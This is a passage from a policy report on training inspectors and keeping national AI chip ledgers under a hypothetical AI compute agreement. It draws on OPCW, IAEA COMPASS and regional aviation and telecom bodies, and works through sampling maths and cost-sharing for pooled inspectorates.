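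Kenya has also had plenty of help with the Convention itself. Indian officials spent five days in Kenya in June 2024, and Kenyan officials visited India that September. In April 2025 Kenya sent people to both the course on declarations and the conference in Windhoek. Yet in July 2025 it still had no reported law, only a draft "under development and consideration". Judging by the global total for March 2026, Kenya probably had no law by then either.

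Kenya evidently has enough contact with the OPCW. Unlike most states without a law, it answered the Secretariat's request for an update in 2025, and its officials could have had their draft reviewed for free. Ministers, other ministries or parliament are probably causing the delay, though the OPCW's published record doesn't show which. Training chemists and emergency workers doesn't change their priorities. The July count also came only ten months after the visit to India, which is a short time to pass a bill, so the mentoring may still lead to a law.

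Kenya has still gained from the programme. Doctors who took the hospital course will be better prepared if a chlorine tanker overturns in Nairobi, whatever parliament has done. But the national authority may have no more power to demand a company's production figures than it had in 1997.

### Is the programme worth having?

The programme's defenders can argue that it gives African states what they need. A state with no declarable chemical plant gains little from training in declarations, but every state has hospitals, and toxic chemicals pass through most ports. African governments helped choose the programme's objectives, and their priorities included emergency response, safety and laboratories.

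The defenders can also appeal to the political bargain behind the Convention. *Enhancing the Role of the OPCW in Building Africa's Capacity* (Broodryk and Stott, 2011) reports that virtually all African states accept the need to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, as long as this doesn't hold back peaceful uses of the same materials. On this view, fellowships and laboratory equipment are part of what states get in return for accepting controls, and cutting them to pay for more courses on declarations would break the deal.

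The OPCW believes such benefits also attract new members. South Sudan's foreign minister was a guest at the 2023 exercise in Algiers and signed a joint statement about joining as soon as possible. But the Convention still had 193 members in March 2026, so South Sudan had not yet joined.

Critics can reply that the OPCW promised to judge the sixth phase by its results, and that the clearest result stopped improving after the first year. Odette Melono, the OPCW's deputy head, made a milder version of this criticism at Windhoek, noting that only 48% of African members had the necessary laws. A course on treating chemical burns is also much easier to arrange than a vote in parliament, and nobody lobbies against it. The year's report mostly records events and attendance, so readers can easily mistake the amount of activity for evidence that the programme is effective.

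The training may also favor countries that are already good at applying for it. Algeria, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Uganda appear repeatedly in the attendance lists, while Benin and Guinea, which have no reported law, don't appear.

For chemicals, the defenders probably have the better argument. If a country has no plants to declare, a weak system of declarations does limited harm, and better hospitals are worth having. An AI agreement would be different, because the states that most need help would all have large data centers to declare. For those states, 22 activities on responding to AI accidents and one on declarations would be the wrong balance.

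### What would carry over to AI

An AI inspectorate could train officials much more intensively than the OPCW does, because it would have far fewer of them to train. Eight host states with nine-person authorities would have 72 officials in total. The OPCW found places for about 850 Africans in one year, so putting all 72 through a four-stage series like the one for French-speaking police should be manageable. The plans the OPCW gives people to follow after a course would also be worth copying, but with a more specific task. For example, an inspector might have to check the chips at one site within six months and send the report to an instructor for comments.

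The main difficulty is that knowledge of AI hardware goes out of date much faster than knowledge of chemistry. The OPCW held a course in chemical analysis at a Pretoria laboratory in June 2024 and scheduled another there for June 2026, and the methods for separating and identifying compounds taught at the first would still be useful at the second. By contrast, an official who had learned to estimate chip numbers from a power meter at a site full of H100s would overestimate the number at a GB200 site by about half. This is a guess, but a course on AI chips probably needs rewriting with every generation of hardware.

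Much of what an inspector needs to know would go out of date more slowly than knowledge of particular chips. Drawing a random sample of serial numbers, interviewing a nervous manager and keeping evidence fit for a court will be much the same in ten years. Long courses should concentrate on skills like these, which a customs academy could also teach. To keep inspectors' technical knowledge current, the inspectorate could send out a reference sheet for each new chip and keep a specialist on call. It could also run short online refreshers, as the OPCW does for its East African instructors, who had their fifth in April 2025.

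Teachers would be harder to find for AI verification than for chemistry. The OPCW can ask India to mentor Kenya because India has experience implementing the Convention, but no government has yet run a system of declarations for AI chips. The OPCW's own first training programme on AI, a workshop in Shanghai in June 2025, covered the use of AI in chemical safety and security, so it offers little to data center inspectors.

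Some of the trainers a state needs may already work for its government. Malaysia's chemical weapons authority knows how to collect declarations from reluctant companies and how to escort foreign inspectors. It could teach both skills to a new AI office without sending anyone abroad or revealing the customers of Malaysian data centers to a foreign government. Foreign specialists would then only have to teach what is specific to AI.

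Trainees would also need somewhere to practice. In September 2024 the OPCW ended a course in Morocco with a field exercise at a working petrochemical company, where emergency teams applied what they had learned that week. An AI inspectorate could similarly borrow part of a data center and plant problems for trainees to find, such as replica servers with genuine-looking labels, a missing rack, or a gap in the usage logs. Data center companies might object to having students near their customers' machines. A small teaching cluster of older chips would avoid that problem and would be good enough for practicing everything except inspections of the newest hardware.

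## IAEA help for weak national accounting systems, and a comparable ledger for AI chips

Even a well-trained inspector can't tell that a chip is missing without a reliable list of the chips that should be there. Nuclear safeguards depend on such lists, which each state keeps of its own uranium and plutonium. The IAEA helps states whose records are poor, and since 2020 it has offered a few of them a tailored program called COMPASS. The program has led to new rules and more training, but there is little public evidence on whether the records improved. A state could keep a similar ledger for AI chips, which would be easier to maintain than a nuclear one because officials can count chips exactly. However, it would provide less evidence of whether anyone had broken the agreement.

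### What an SSAC does

A state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC) includes the record of how much nuclear material a country has and where it is, and the rules and officials that keep that record accurate. Setting one up means creating an authority, passing laws and regulations, and establishing accounting procedures (Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-building Initiative For SSACs And SRAs (COMPASS)*, 2021). The state has to account for everything it receives, produces and ships (Mutluer, *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, 2021). The IAEA counted 182 countries with this duty when it announced its second group of COMPASS states. A few regional bodies keep accounts for several states together.

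The IAEA's work starts from these accounts. A state sends an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies it. The state then reports changes, and inspectors compare its reports with their own measurements and other information, such as satellite images. Inspectors can't measure everything in a country themselves, so they can easily miss material that the national records leave out. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA acknowledges that its effectiveness depends "to a large extent" on these national and regional systems.

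The IAEA has decided that it can't vouch for a state that doesn't have to report anything, even if the state has very little nuclear material. Some such states have an old form of the "small quantities protocol", which suspends both the state's duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to inspect. For 2018, the IAEA drew a favorable conclusion about all 182 states where it applied safeguards, including 35 with the old protocol. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it drew conclusions about only 175 of 190 states, and the other 15 all had the old protocol. An AI inspectorate would do well to adopt the stricter policy from the start.

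### Weak systems and late reports

The IAEA restricts circulation of its full annual safeguards reports, so detailed figures on weak systems are hard to find. One report that has become public, the *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), found that a quarter of states had no safeguards authority or no contact who responded to the IAEA. In another quarter, the authority didn't respond satisfactorily. The IAEA had seen only modest improvement over the previous few years.

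Many of the reports that states owed the IAEA were late or missing. By March 2019, 12 states still owed a total of 36 stock lists and balance reports for 2018, and 14 states with small quantities of material had never sent their initial inventory. Another 18 had sent more than a fifth of their accounting reports over 40 days late. Twenty-four states with an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to information and places, had submitted no declarations under it for the year.

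The figures the IAEA did receive weren't always reliable. Some national authorities lacked the legal power, staff or technical skill to check what nuclear plants told them, and some weren't independent of the plants. At some facilities the IAEA found biased or poor measurements. Training can improve the measurements, but it can't make officials independent of a plant that their own ministry owns. Indonesia could face this problem with AI, since its state investment fund owns part of DayOne.

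Other difficulties arose outside the accounting office. About a tenth of states caused problems over inspectors' visas, and more than a tenth of the IAEA's equipment shipments had problems at customs. If a donor trained only the AI authority, the immigration service could still delay inspections.

The nuclear system can tolerate many weak authorities because most nuclear material is in other states. In 2018, the IAEA could vouch only for declared material in 104 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Together these states held about 2% of the material under safeguards, and most of the weakest authorities are probably in this group. AI host states, by contrast, all have large data centers, so a lot of computing power would go unchecked if half of them didn't answer the inspectorate's letters properly.

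### Courses and advisory missions

The IAEA's most widely used help is training. In the year to June 2025 it held more than 20 events and trained over 358 experts from 147 states, an average of two or three per state. It also runs a nine-month traineeship for young professionals from developing countries, which took eight people in 2024 and has taken 191 since 1983. The IAEA designed one course that year, on evaluating material balances, for a single country.

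The IAEA's secure reporting portal may help weak authorities as much as some of the training courses do. By June 2025, 127 states used it to submit their reports. The portal keeps a log of past exchanges, so a new official can see what the country declared and what the IAEA asked about it. An AI inspectorate could build a similar portal before it trained anyone.

A state that wants a closer look at its system can ask for an advisory mission called ISSAS (IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service). The team makes a preparatory visit, then returns to review laws and procedures, interview officials and watch how staff handle the accounts. It writes a report and agrees on an action plan with the government. Since 2021 the guidelines have also included criteria that a state can use to assess itself beforehand, and Bangladesh was the first to try this, as Yamada notes in *Fulfilling safeguards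 obligations with IAEA assistance* (2022).

Tajikistan had such a mission, as well as a national training course and practice with the reporting software. It now trains officials from neighboring countries, which suggests that the help had a lasting effect. But the IAEA carried out only 24 missions between 2004 and late 2021. The reports are also confidential, so a government is more likely to admit its weaknesses, but other countries can't easily find out whether it followed the advice.

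### How COMPASS works

The IAEA launched COMPASS in September 2020 because some states needed longer and more tailored support than separate courses could give. The name stands for Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs. An SRA is the state or regional authority responsible for safeguards. The pilot ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The second round began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

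Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* page for applicants. The IAEA considers a strong SSAC especially important when a state is planning or building a nuclear facility or taking on new reporting duties. At least two of the four states in the second round fit that description, since Bangladesh has a nuclear power plant at Rooppur, where the program held a mock inspection, and Bolivia updated its small quantities protocol in 2024.

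The IAEA doesn't seem to have picked the states in the worst condition. Five of the 11 states that took part (Bangladesh, Ghana, Jordan, Türkiye and Uzbekistan) had already received the agency's strongest conclusion for 2018, that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. That conclusion concerns the material and doesn't prove that the accounting was good. Still, a program that relies on applications will tend to miss governments that don't answer letters. An AI inspectorate that wanted to reach the weakest hosts would have to approach them itself.

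Each state in the second round was to go through the same steps. An ISSAS mission identifies what it needs in six areas. Officials and the IAEA then agree a work plan with a timetable and performance indicators, and the IAEA matches the state with up to three partner governments that have relevant experience. The six areas would suit an assessment of chip accounting too:

| Area that COMPASS assesses | Comparable question about AI chips |
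|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | Can officials make an owner hand over serial numbers? |
| Accounting, control and reporting | Does each site count its chips on a fixed date and explain any difference? |
| Export and import controls | Do customs records identify individual chips? |
| Information systems | Can one database follow a chip from the port to its rack? |
| National inspections and help for IAEA inspectors | Do officials check sites before the inspectorate arrives? |
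| Resources, recruitment and training | Who keeps the ledger when the registrar resigns? |

Preparation took up much of the first year. The IAEA's *Progress brief* on the 2024 to 2026 cycle lists 16 activities in 2024, and about half appear to have been launch events and meetings with the four governments. The rest included training for Bangladesh's regulator in nuclear accounting and help for Ghana in writing procedures. Bolivia's advisory mission wasn't complete until March 2025, more than a third of the way through the cycle.

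Ghana's legal review involved the people who would have to change the law. According to the Ghana Embassy in Vienna, staff from the nuclear regulator and the Attorney General's Department reviewed the country's nuclear law and safeguards regulations with the IAEA at a four-day workshop in February 2025. If a regulator attends alone, it may get good advice but then have to persuade government lawyers who are unfamiliar with the subject.

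Partners can do some work that IAEA staff would otherwise have to do. *The IAEA Comprehensive Capacity-Building Initiative for SSACs and SRAs (COMPASS)* (2022), by Aparo, Derrough and colleagues, describes foreign experts helping states draft procedures and design national training programs. The partners include the United States and Russia, and COMPASS depends on voluntary contributions. Saudi Arabia received help in the pilot and then helped fund the second round.

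### What COMPASS has achieved

The pilot involved 96 activities, or about 14 per state. The IAEA credits it with new "laws, regulations and/or procedures" across the seven states and with better technical capabilities. That wording doesn't show how many states passed a law and how many only changed procedures.

In the IAEA's *COMPASS* summary of the pilot, Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an assistant director at Malaysia's nuclear regulator, calls the program "a game changer" that helped Malaysia find the gaps in its safeguards. She says that over two years it helped the regulator, the Department of Atomic Energy, review its regulations, write technical guidelines and license conditions, and improve staff training.

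The license conditions may be the most useful of these. A regulator can usually attach a condition to a license without new legislation, and an operator who ignores it risks losing the license. Malaysia could similarly require a chip inventory as a condition of investment approval, at least for new data centers.

Her account is still praise from a recipient, published on the website of the organization that helped her. It lists what the department produced but doesn't show whether Malaysia's reports became more accurate or reached Vienna sooner. The IAEA could check this by comparing the number of late reports and corrections in its own records before and after the pilot.

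The results of the second round are even less clear. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, announced in November 2026 that the round was complete, but it gives no results for any of the four states. The IAEA has tracked progress against the work plans every quarter, and it promised a final report and a longer-term evaluation. Until those appear, COMPASS is better evidence about how to organize help than about how well the help works.

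### The material balance

Nuclear accountants check their records with a simple formula:

Unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. It should end the year with 1,010 kg. If staff then measure 1,005 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for.

This doesn't mean that anyone stole it, since scales are imprecise and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. A gap of 5 kg is unremarkable if the plant's measurements typically produce an error of 4 kg in the balance, but it needs explaining if the typical error is 1 kg. The IAEA routinely prepares these evaluations for plants that handle loose material such as powder and have more than one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

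The numbers come from three kinds of report. One records each change in the stock, one lists what staff found when they physically checked it, and one combines the two into a balance. The IAEA also divides a country into areas with separate accounts, so that a national total doesn't hide a shortage at one plant.

### A ledger for AI chips

The same formula works for chips. Suppose a host state starts the year with 20,000 AI chips, and companies then import 5,000, export 500 and scrap 300. The ledger should show 24,200. If a full count finds only 24,150, then 50 chips are missing.

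Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder because inspectors can count them one by one, as they can with finished fuel assemblies, so there is no measurement error. The difference between the number of chips recorded and the number counted should be zero, and any discrepancy means a clerical mistake, an unrecorded move or a theft.

The ledger should have a line for each chip, with its serial number, model, owner and location, because the total alone wouldn't reveal a substitution. An operator could sell 50 new chips, put 50 old ones in their place and still have 24,200. Repairs also need to be recorded chip by chip, since replacing a faulty chip changes the serial numbers but not the total.

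An official can check the 5,000 imports against the seller's invoices and the exporting country's records, and the 500 exports against the records of the country that received them. If the exporting country recorded 5,300 chips leaving for the host state, somebody has to account for the other 300. Scrap is the hardest entry to check because no buyer or foreign customs office can confirm it. A smuggler's simplest option may therefore be to report working chips as broken. The authority could require owners to keep broken chips until an official has seen them destroyed.

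Chip reports would also have to be quicker than nuclear ones, because a 40-day delay would cover nearly half of a three-month training run. Large sites could update the ledger automatically whenever staff install or remove a chip, and the authority could then ask for a full stock list once or twice a year.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to look at all 24,200 chips, because they can check a random sample from the ledger. If N is the number of chips listed and d is the number absent, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

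n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/d))

If inspectors check n chips out of N, each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. The chance that all d missing chips are left out of the sample is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives the formula. If 24,200 chips are listed and 50 are missing, n is about 1,400.

| Chips absent out of 24,200 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
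|---|---|
| 1 | 22,990 |
| 10 | 6,260 |
| 50 | 1,410 |
| 200 | 360 |
| 1,700 | 43 |

The number of chips inspectors must check falls quickly as the number missing rises, so their workload depends on the agreement's purpose. Around 1,700 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in three months, enough to reach the stricter of the proposed limits. Checking 43 chips would probably reveal a theft on that scale. Detecting 50 missing chips would take a larger sample and makes more sense if the aim is to catch smuggling early.

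Spreading the theft across several data centers wouldn't help the thief much. Suppose 34 sites of this size each lost 50 chips, for a total of 1,700. If inspectors checked 43 chips at every site, they would have about a 9% chance of finding a gap at any given site, but about a 95% chance of finding at least one across all 34. They might not recognize its importance, because a single missing chip looks like a clerical error. Inspectors who find a gap should therefore take a larger sample and tell their colleagues at other sites.

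The formula assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip is missing. If replica servers fool them half the time, inspectors have to check about 2,800 chips instead of 1,400. The company also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

Even 1,400 chips could be disruptive to check. If each server holds eight, a random sample would be spread across about 1,150 of the site's 3,025 servers, and the operator won't want to shut down that many. Inspectors could compromise by reading the labels on the full sample and properly testing a few dozen chips chosen at random from it. Reading the labels would reveal small thefts, and the tests would probably reveal a large theft hidden with replicas.

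### Where the analogy fails

Nuclear material gives off radiation that inspectors can measure, and handling it can leave traces. Inspectors can wipe surfaces at a site and send the samples to a laboratory that looks for signs of undeclared work. The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025. AI chips leave no comparable traces, so a swab won't show that a chip was once in a building. A chip stored in a warehouse looks like any other electronics. A running cluster draws power, but a power check can easily miss a small number of chips.

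Serial numbers make up for some of this. If police find a smuggled H100 abroad, they can trace it to the ledger it disappeared from, provided nobody has altered the number.

The IAEA's seals and cameras would be only partly suited to tracking AI chips. The agency checked more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. A seal would work well on a crate of spare chips that nobody needs to open, but technicians need access to working servers for repairs.

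A bigger problem is that a developer can carry out a forbidden training run with all 24,200 chips still in their racks and the ledger accurate. By contrast, a state that makes a bomb from declared uranium normally has to take it out of its declared use, which should eventually cause a discrepancy in the accounts. The ledger wouldn't show what the chips had computed, but investigators could use it to work out the largest run the site could support and which company's logs to ask for.

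The ledger doesn't include chips that nobody declares, and the formula still balances if a company leaves 3,000 chips out of both the opening stock and the closing count. Sampling from the list won't find them either, because it tests only whether listed chips exist. Inspectors also need to pick chips at random in the building and look them up in the ledger. This would catch undeclared chips in a declared data center, but not those in a building the authority doesn't know about.

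The IAEA also cannot always rule out undeclared nuclear material, and it says so. For 2024, it concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 92 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it concluded only that declared material was in peaceful use. An AI inspectorate should keep the same two conclusions separate, so that nobody mistakes an accurate ledger for proof that a country has no hidden chips.

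Chips would be easiest to hide during the first inventory, particularly in a country like Malaysia, which has never counted its chip imports. Manufacturers' sales records are the best check on that inventory, because a few companies design most of the world's AI chips. The records won't cover chips that were later sold through resellers. To find these, a government could let owners register them without penalty for the first 90 days and then make it an offense to have an unregistered chip.

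## Regional pooling of expertise among small states

A state with two large data centers may need an AI cluster specialist for only a few weeks a year, so it struggles to justify hiring one. Several such states could share a specialist instead. Governments already pool expertise for chemical emergencies, laboratory analysis, aviation safety and telecommunications. Shared training has the best record and requires the least from participating states. Joint regulators with real powers are rare. No regional AI body outside Europe is known to have inspectors or legal powers.

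### Four degrees of pooling

| Degree | What the members share | What each state keeps | Existing case | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | Instructors and a place to practice | All checking and enforcement | Chemical emergency courses in Jinja, Uganda | A teaching cluster with planted problems |
| Shared technical service | A laboratory or a team of analysts | Collecting evidence and acting on it | Algerian chemical laboratory | A laboratory that tests suspect chips |
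| Shared inspectors | People who visit sites | Powers of entry and final decisions | East African aviation agency, in part | A roster of chip and power inspectors |
| Joint regulator | An office that issues licenses or enforces rules | Parliament, police and courts | Eastern Caribbean aviation authority | One office that registers every member's data centers |

States can pool expertise to different degrees, from sending officials on a course, which reveals nothing about their data centers, to joining a joint regulator, which gives foreigners a say in who may run them. A group could also pool some functions and not others, sharing its training and laboratories while each member kept its own inspectors.

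### What pooling saves

Suppose k states share specialists and equipment that cost F a year, and each state also spends v on its own staff. If they split the shared cost equally:

Yearly cost per state = F/k + v

The table uses illustrative figures of $3 million for F and $0.4 million for v.

| Members | Cost per state | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 2 | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |
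| 3 | $1.4 million | $4.2 million |
| 6 | $0.9 million | $5.4 million |
| 10 | $0.7 million | $7.0 million |

Six states acting alone would spend $20.4 million in total, nearly four times what they would spend as a group. Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Adding a third member cuts each partner's bill by $500,000 and adding a sixth cuts it by only $100,000, so three neighbors have little reason to delay if a fourth is reluctant to join.

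The formula assumes that F stays the same as the group grows, which is true only if the members have few sites. If six states have two large sites each, and three inspectors spend two weeks at every site twice a year, the work occupies about four people full time. Without pooling, each state would probably want at least two inspectors in case one resigned, for a total of at least twelve. But if every state had ten sites, the group would need about 18 inspectors, the same as six separate teams of three. Malaysia, with 55 operating data centers, would therefore save less by sharing inspectors than a neighbor with two data centers. It could still benefit from sharing a laboratory, or from borrowing a specialist when one of its own leaves.

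Pooling can also reveal activity that separate authorities would miss. If a customer split a training run between DayOne's sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, an analyst with both countries' usage reports could add the two parts together.

### Shared training in Jinja

Since 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has run chemical emergency courses at a center in Jinja, Uganda, for members of the East African Community, a bloc of eight states. The Observer's *Prohibition of chemical weapons is a great move* reports that the first course lasted five days and that Czech, British and American experts trained 45 people from five countries.

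East Africans took over the teaching within three years. OPCW's *East African Community Takes Strides Toward Chemical Emergency Capacity* (2019) reports that regional instructors led the course for the first time that year, and an OPCW officer said this had been the goal from the start. The OPCW continued to train instructors, and OPCW (2020) describes a trainers' course with 12 participants from four countries. By December 2024 the main course had reached its seventh edition, which 35 people from seven countries attended.

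The center has been less successful at becoming financially independent. Britain still paid for the 2024 course, and the Czech fire service gave technical help. Uganda has asked other members of the Convention to help it set up a permanent academy (see Daily Monitor's *Uganda pushing for chemical weapon academy*). The region can now supply much of the teaching, but the courses might stop if Britain stopped funding them.

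The pool of teachers is also fairly small. In Nile Post's *Uganda Hosts Africa Region Training to Prevent Illicit Chemical Transfers*, a Ugandan minister counts 140 police and soldiers trained to respond to chemical incidents but only five instructors certified to teach others. These numbers don't measure how well anyone would perform in a real emergency. Instructors from the region later taught at the 2023 exercise in Algiers, which is the best sign that they would do well.

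An AI version could start quickly, because no member would have to open its data centers to the others. A group could put a small teaching cluster in one country and hold a course there every year. The group should expect to rely on outside teachers for the first few years, as Jinja did, and probably on outside money for longer.

### The Algerian laboratory

The OPCW sends samples from inspections and investigations to a network of laboratories that have passed its tests. In April 2024 it added a laboratory of Algeria's gendarmerie, the first in Africa to qualify since 2006. A German army research institute helped the laboratory under a project that lasted 41 months, according to Diplomat Magazine.

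The laboratory lost its place within two years. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (March 2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, none of them in Africa.

The likely reason is that the Algerian laboratory reported a chemical that wasn't in the samples in a test held between April and August 2025. It correctly identified six of the seven chemicals that the organizers had put in, which would have earned it a B and placed it among the best five of 17 regular participants. OPCW (2025) shows that this single false positive brought its grade down to an F. To stay in the network, a laboratory normally has to take a test every year, and its last three results must be three A's or two A's and a B. The Algerian laboratory did not take part in the following test.

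The rule is harsh but sensible, since a false positive in a real investigation could lead the OPCW to accuse a country of using chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate could test its analysts similarly by sending them usage logs with hidden evidence of a forbidden training run. It should also include logs from innocent work and fail anyone who reports a violation in them.

Other African laboratories may qualify soon. Since 2019 Britain has funded a project to establish a designated laboratory in Africa, which has trained chemists from Kenya and Nigeria (OPCW, 2024). In the latest test, laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa each earned a B (OPCW, 2026). Either could meet the grade requirement by earning an A in each of its next two tests. The Kenyan laboratory, which took the test as an unscored trial, found three of the seven chemicals well enough to count. Seven years of support have clearly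 improved some laboratories but haven't yet produced one that the OPCW will send samples to.

It is debatable how much Africa lost when the Algerian laboratory dropped out. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that members of the network work for the OPCW, which doesn't disclose which laboratory analyzes which sample. African governments never had a special claim on the laboratory in Algiers, and the OPCW can send African samples to Finland or Singapore. The laboratory's more obvious benefit to the region was training. It helped run a sampling course in February 2025 for 25 people from 21 African countries, and OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Training Course for African States Parties* (2026) announced another in Algiers for April 2026.

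A laboratory that checks whether chips are genuine wouldn't need to be regional, because an official can ship a suspect chip anywhere. Two or three good laboratories could serve the whole world, and host states would avoid the cost of keeping one up to standard. But usage logs contain trade secrets, and a government may refuse to let them leave the country, so analysts may have to travel to the logs.

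### Shared inspectors in aviation

Every country with an airline needs inspectors who understand aircraft, but many have too few aircraft to keep a full team busy. In 2004 a meeting in Montréal recommended that states pool their resources to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda responded in 2007 by founding the Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA), which Rwanda and Burundi later joined (Akandonda, 2017).

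According to ICAO's *Support Provided to EAC Partner States by EAC CASSOA*, CASSOA trains its members' inspectors and has developed a common examination system. It also visits each member to check whether its rules match the EAC's model laws and whether it has fixed the problems that ICAO's auditors found, then follows up on its recommendations. The members still have their own aviation authorities, so CASSOA supplements national inspectors.

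The follow-up visits are worth copying because a regional agency can continue them for as long as it exists, and its staff get to know the officials and the laws. COMPASS, by comparison, helps individual states improve their accounting for nuclear material for two or three years.

Regional aviation bodies don't necessarily gain powers as they get older. ICAO sorts them into levels, the lowest of which covers advice and coordination (Radu, 2017). The Caribbean Community's oversight body grew out of a 2001 arrangement and took its current form in 2008, but ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs* (2025) still places it at the lowest level. Governments may want advice without giving up control, so this isn't necessarily a failure.

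A shared roster of AI inspectors would go further than CASSOA's visits. Each member could train two inspectors and lend them to the others for a few weeks a year, and a coordinator could match them to visits. The inspectors would need the same training and report forms, or their counts wouldn't be comparable. Their employers would also need to agree in writing not to recall them early, since a customs service that has lent its best auditor will want the auditor back when it gets busy.

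### Joint regulators in the Eastern Caribbean

States can also give a regional body the power to decide. In a legal study of regional aviation bodies, Ratajczyk calls such delegation a powerful tool because it lets states carry out a safety function in the same way across a region. But Ratajczyk identifies only one example of far-reaching delegation, the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. It licenses and inspects aviation for six small island states, including Saint Lucia and Grenada. Each state has passed its own aviation act to give the authority its powers.

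A joint regulator makes it easier to keep standards consistent across member states, but its mistakes affect all of them. In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that aviation oversight in the Eastern Caribbean fell short of international standards, and it downgraded every member of the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority. If six AI host states shared one regulator and other parties stopped trusting it, all six would lose credibility.

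Five small states founded the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) in 2000, when they were negotiating as a group to end the monopoly of the British company Cable & Wireless. ECTEL employs the specialists, who assess applications and recommend rules. National commissions deal with the companies in each country, and national ministers issue the main licenses. Each state gets expert advice but still makes its own decisions.

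ECTEL is probably the better model for AI. An expert group could examine a data center's chip inventory and power readings, and a national official could then decide whether to fine the owner. The official could ignore the group's advice, but an AI agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the experts to send their findings to the inspectorate as well.

Both Caribbean bodies also had unusually good conditions for pooling expertise. Their members speak English, have similar legal systems and share a supreme court, and none is large enough to dominate the rest. The likely AI hosts have much less in common. Malaysia and Indonesia, for example, have different legal systems and compete for the same investors.

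### Members that don't pay

The EAC shows how badly a shared budget can fall short when members do not pay. The Standard's *How East African Community's expansion has triggered financial troubles* reports that EAC member states paid about 58% of what they owed for 2024–25. South Sudan paid 7%, the Democratic Republic of the Congo 14% and Burundi 19%. By January 28, 2026, member states had paid only 38% of that year's contributions to the main budget, and members of the regional assembly had gone months without their allowances (The Citizen's *Crisis in EAC finances triggers scrutiny over non-paying states*).

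Some of these governments were dealing with wars at home, and the EAC had been asking poor members for large sums. It changed its formula in July 2026. Members now pay half of the $67.7 million budget in equal shares of about $4.2 million and the other half according to their income per person (The New Times, *What's next for EAC defaulters*). The leaders also canceled half of all arrears (Burundi Times, *EAC’s newest members at 0% payment as outstanding contributions hit $80 million*). This may help the poorest members start paying again, but members that had paid on time could reasonably regret it.

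If three of the six members in the example above stopped paying, the other three would each have to pay $1.4 million instead of $0.9 million to keep the same specialists. That is still far less than the $3.4 million it would cost to act alone, so they would have a financial reason to stay. But they may refuse to cover the missing payments, and the group would then cut staff. Missed payments would hurt an AI group more than most regional bodies, because an unpaid cluster specialist can easily find another job.

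Aviation offers a partial solution to funding regional bodies. CASSOA receives its members' contributions through their civil aviation authorities, and its board has considered a levy. Even so, in The New Times' *Shortage of funds hinders regional civil aviation body operations*, its director complained that a budget of $2.2 million from five members was too small. The third edition of ICAO's manual on setting up such bodies added guidance on financing, which suggests that funding problems are common.

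A levy on data centers would be easier to bear. If six states had twelve 100 MW sites between them, a charge of $2,500 per megawatt would raise the whole $3 million. That is a small charge for the owner of a data center, which costs about $30 million per megawatt to build. The law should require owners to pay the group directly, because a finance ministry that collects the money first may keep it.

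### Neighbors, secrets and courts

Charging by the megawatt would make the largest host the largest contributor, which would probably expect to choose the director and have its own sites inspected leniently. Equal votes would limit that state's influence, but it could still threaten to leave. If one of six members paid half of the $3 million and then left, the others' contributions would rise from $300,000 to $600,000 each, assuming costs stayed the same. A group of states of similar size is therefore safer, even if it has fewer members.

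Governments may also not want a neighbor's officials in their data centers. A visiting inspector could learn which companies are customers, how well the site is guarded and whether the army uses it. In Southeast Asia, commercial interests also conflict. Singapore has much of the region's expertise, but the data center operator DayOne is based there, and Indonesia's state fund owns part of the company. Malaysia might reasonably object if officials from either country inspected DayOne's competitors in Johor.

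These worries needn't rule out pooling, since Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC. Because the inspections are reciprocal, each country has something to lose by leaking the other's secrets. A state with no data centers of its own would have less to lose, so its inspectors might need closer supervision. The group could also let a host reject individual inspectors, but not so many that it blocks the visit.

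States that pool expertise would still need their own laws. Foreign inspectors need a legal right to enter, and a court will want to know who collected the evidence and under what authority. Each parliament would have to recognize the group's inspectors and make their reports admissible as evidence. The group could share the lawyers who draft these clauses, and it could begin work in each state once that state had passed them. Only the host state's prosecutors could bring a case there. Even in the EU, where Euratom inspectors have the legal right to enter nuclear plants, criminal cases go to national courts.

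### Regional AI bodies in late 2026

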